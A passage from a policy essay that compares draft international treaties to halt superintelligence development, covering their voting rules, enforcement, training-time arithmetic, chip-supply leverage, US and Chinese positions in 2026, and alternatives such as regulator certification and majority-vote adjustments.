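The draft would also let any member act alone against a project it credibly believed was aimed at superintelligence. Sanctions would normally come first, but the permitted measures include sabotage and military strikes. A strike would destroy the chips but leave national law unchanged, so it would enforce the treaty without overriding anyone's decision. Its legal basis is also doubtful, because Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one.

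The drafters name a precedent for nearly every article, usually an arms-control treaty. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the START agreements on nuclear arsenals and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, among others. It does not list the Bonn Powers, and no published proposal on frontier AI is known to be modelled on them. Arms control was the more natural model because the drafters needed an agreement between two great powers, whereas the Bonn Powers apply to a small country that foreign troops had entered after a war.

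### Two other drafts

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its website publishes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording as the MIRI draft but has very different voting rules. Article III would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, a conference of all the parties would elect the other ten, and no member would have a veto. If the members could not agree on a threshold change within 24 hours, they would decide it by simple majority vote.

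With all 15 members voting, eight could lower a training threshold. The quorum is ten, so if only ten attended, six votes would be enough. Even if the United States and China both voted against a lower limit, they would have to apply it. Amending the main text, which includes the voting rules, would be much harder, because any party, including the United States, could block an amendment.

The two drafts also differ on what happens if the agency does not respond. Under the book's draft, a medium-sized run may go ahead after 30 days without a response, although the agency can extend the deadline. The agency's power therefore resembles a veto, whereas the MIRI draft requires its approval before a run starts. If the agency were overworked, the book's draft could let dangerous runs go ahead, while MIRI's could delay harmless ones.

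*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on training runs above the same threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but no power to override national governments. Each state would enforce the ban through its own law, test a plan for quickly stopping a dangerous run, and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The parties would later negotiate the creation of an international agency to adjust the thresholds.

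Under Miotti's treaty, if the American government ignored a prohibited training run, other states could complain to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The book's draft would handle this case much better if the United States had signed it. But it would require the permanent members to give up the protection of their veto, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946, so they are less likely to sign it than either of the other two drafts.

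### How quickly a training run can finish

The value of an emergency power depends on how long a dangerous run takes. Assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. Sixteen of them perform 6.4 × 10^15, so the time they need to reach the monitored threshold is:

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

With 10,000 chips, the total is 4 × 10^18 operations per second, and the time to reach the prohibited level is:

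10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

Scher and colleagues assume faster training with less precise arithmetic, and calculate that the 16 chips would need 7.3 days. On their assumptions, the 10,000 chips would need just over a day.

Suppose that a company in a member state starts an undeclared run on 10,000 chips, and that another member's intelligence service notices it the next day. Under the MIRI draft's procedure for disputes, events could go as follows:

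1. **Noon on 1 March.** The run begins.
2. **Noon on 2 March.** The other member notifies the company's government of its concern.
3. **Midnight on 3 March.** The government has to acknowledge the message by now, 36 hours after receiving it.
4. **Morning of 4 March.** The run passes 10^24 FLOP.
5. **7 March.** The government's explanation is due.

The other member could ask for a challenge inspection instead of waiting, but the Council would have to approve it, and the government would then have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. The inspectors would reach the site in time only if the United States and China agreed within hours.

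The thirty-day rule raises a different problem, because it can cancel a change that neither Council member vetoed. Suppose researchers discover a training method that makes models dangerous at only 10^21 FLOP, and on 1 March the Director-General lowers the monitored threshold from 10^22 to 10^21. The change lapses unless both members approve it by 31 March. If it lapses, anyone with 16 chips could do a 10^21 FLOP training run in under two days without telling anybody.

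In a month, 10,000 chips could perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the prohibited amount. Diplomatic agreement can take much longer. The states that oversee Bosnia, for example, could not agree on a new High Representative in six months.

A lapse would be less serious for a run above 10^22 FLOP in a declared facility, because the American or the Chinese inspector could still refuse to approve it. Since both countries must agree, either can stop a run at a data centre by refusing, but either can also end a restriction by refusing in the Council.

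The drafters could reverse the default so that an emergency restriction stayed in force until the Council voted to lift it. The Allies made the opposite change in West Germany in 1951, when they decided that a German law would stay in force if they disagreed about it. Letting AI restrictions last indefinitely unless lifted would give the Director-General great power, since a single Council member could keep a mistaken one in force because it hurt a rival. As a compromise, the drafters could allow one thirty-day extension if an independent panel found that the danger remained.

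The Council would also have to keep lowering the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 FLOP a little over four years from now, and 16 unmonitored chips could perform that much computation in 18 days. The draft restricts research for this reason. If the research ban worked only partly, the United States and China would have to agree repeatedly to lower the limits.

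### What could replace troops and loans

The Allies had troops in West Germany, and Austria and Greece needed their lenders' money. An AI authority would have no such leverage over the United States or China, which host most frontier development. Either country could refuse to join and could veto any attempt to impose a treaty through the Security Council.

Restricting the supply of chips is the most promising alternative to enforcing a treaty with troops. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. The United States and a few partners could therefore keep advanced chips from a country that stayed outside the treaty. But chips already installed would keep working, and China has its own chipmakers. The United States would also be one of the states controlling the supply, so other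 states could hardly use this method against it.

Another difficulty is that TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims and would not accept as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects the island's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Another option is to build chips with locks that would disable them unless several countries kept renewing their licences. The authority could then switch off a data centre by letting the licences lapse, much as the League of Nations' commissioner in Austria could stop a spending plan by not releasing the loan. One estimate is that it would take two to five years to develop locks that could resist a government's attempts to break them. Countries would find even a perfect lock hard to accept, because each would be giving a rival the means to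 shut down computers that its economy depended on.

Market access is a weaker substitute because neither a government laboratory nor a company that keeps its best model to itself has foreign customers to lose.

On-site inspectors can watch a training run and refuse to approve it, but they can't stop a government that expels them. Their expulsion would at least be a warning, much as an illegal plant would have been under Baruch's plan. The other members might then have three days to respond.

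Control of the chip supply could make an override power enforceable against a smaller country. The best sanction available to the United States and China against each other is the threat to resume training if the other is caught cheating. Each government would need reliable inspections for that threat to work, but not an official who could annul its decisions.

### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

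Neither government had endorsed anything like these drafts by early October 2026. The Trump administration had told the UN Security Council a year earlier that it rejected centralised international control of AI. In September 2026 the president promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, September 2026). The companies remain responsible for supervising themselves,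 so the accord gives no regulator, American or foreign, the power to stop a training run.

China has been more enthusiastic about international institutions, but not about outside control. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 stressed respect for national sovereignty. In 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A body that shares technology and coordinates standards would be compatible with both positions, but letting an American inspector stop a training run in Shanghai would conflict with the initiative's emphasis on sovereignty.

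On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune (September 2026) reported.

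These steps resemble the early stages of the path that Scher and colleagues describe, in which the two countries make joint declarations, then set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits. An incident channel is useful even if they never negotiate limits, because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a promise to talk is weak evidence that either country would let the other veto its companies' work. When the MIRI draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still conceded in the abstract that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

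### Objections to an AI override power

An authority with power over AI could end up serving the countries or companies it was supposed to control. Under the MIRI draft, the two Council members would choose the Director-General, pay the budget and receive everything the Technical Body learned, including about other countries' training runs. They could set limits that preserved their own lead. Neither could easily use the Technical Body against the other, since both would have to agree, but this would not protect countries such as France or India if both members wanted to hold others back. The book's draft offers more protection because other countries would hold most of the seats. A court that could review decisions would also help, but neither draft provides one.

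The MIRI draft also raises a worry about concentration of power, because it would put the world's main AI chips under supervision and have governments monitor researchers' employment. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse such measures. They answer that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey whoever builds it, but a reader who doubts either point has less reason to accept the surveillance. The draft avoids one danger of the Baruch Plan, since the Technical Body would supervise other people's training runs and would not build the most powerful systems itself.

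The authority could also make mistakes, because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do and an alarming test result may be wrong. Supporters can reply that a developer can restart a paused run, whereas nobody could undo the release of a model that escaped human control. That justifies pausing a run for a few weeks on incomplete evidence, but not indefinitely. The MIRI draft allows indefinite pauses because its thirty-day limit applies only to changes in the rules, not to orders against a run. A pause order should also lapse unless somebody other than the Technical Body renews it.

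The largest harm from a halt lasting decades would be lost benefits, since it could delay medical treatments and scientific discoveries that more capable models might have produced. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, and the Technical Body could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. These exemptions would preserve some benefits, but probably not those that depend on more capable general models.

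Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk and how far a treaty would reduce it. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. If the chance is 10 per cent, it would be worth delaying even very large benefits for a treaty that removed most of the danger. But the treaty might fail, or might mainly slow down the countries that obeyed it, and the survey does not measure how far it would reduce the risk.

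### The case for starting with national rules

National governments already have most of what an international authority would lack, including jurisdiction over the companies, courts that can hear appeals and police who can enter a data centre. They can also try a rule and repeal it if it works badly, which is much harder once two rivals have written it into a treaty.

An international override power would still depend on national regulators. The MIRI draft requires each state to have an agency that knows the country's researchers and can penalise banned work. The Allies could rely on a competent government in West Germany, but if a country has no AI regulator, the officials who receive a pause order might not know where to enforce it.

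The main argument against delaying an agreement is competition. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A government that expects this will hesitate to impose costly limits at home. Scher and colleagues also argue that delay makes a later agreement harder to verify, because chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities.

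These arguments do not apply to every national rule. A duty to report large training runs or protect model weights from theft would cost a company little and would be useful whether or not China adopted it. But the value of a halt to training depends on other countries halting too. It makes sense to start with the cheap national measures while negotiating limits on training.

### Alternatives without an override power

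*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify national regulators instead of overruling them. It would check whether each country's rules met common standards, and other countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from countries that failed. The national regulator would still make every decision about a particular model.

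Aviation has a similar system. The United States checks whether foreign regulators meet international safety standards. When it downgraded Mexico's regulator in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new American routes until it restored the rating two years later, and nobody had to annul a Mexican law. This worked because Mexico's airlines needed the American market, whereas few countries could realistically refuse American products. The proposal also does not cover military AI. Certification is too slow for an emergency, since an auditor might take months to discover that a regulator had ignored a three-day training run.

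Another option is to let the parties adjust a treaty's limits by majority vote, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, does. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, provided that majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The new limit binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

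The parties to an AI treaty could agree on a training limit and lower it by vote as algorithms improved. Each state would apply the new limit through its own law, and no international official could stop a training run. A dissenting state would have less protection than under a veto, but it would know in advance which subjects the others could vote on. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have in practice made adjustments by consensus, perhaps because the possibility of a vote encourages reluctant states to compromise.

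Six months would be far too long to wait in an emergency, because 10,000 chips could complete about 60 runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time. An AI treaty would need a faster procedure for urgent cases, even if it used the Montreal rule for routine ones. It would also need to define the two groups differently. The most obvious division would be between countries that host frontier developers and the rest, with a majority required in each group. But if only the United States and China counted as hosts, both would have to agree, so each would regain its veto.
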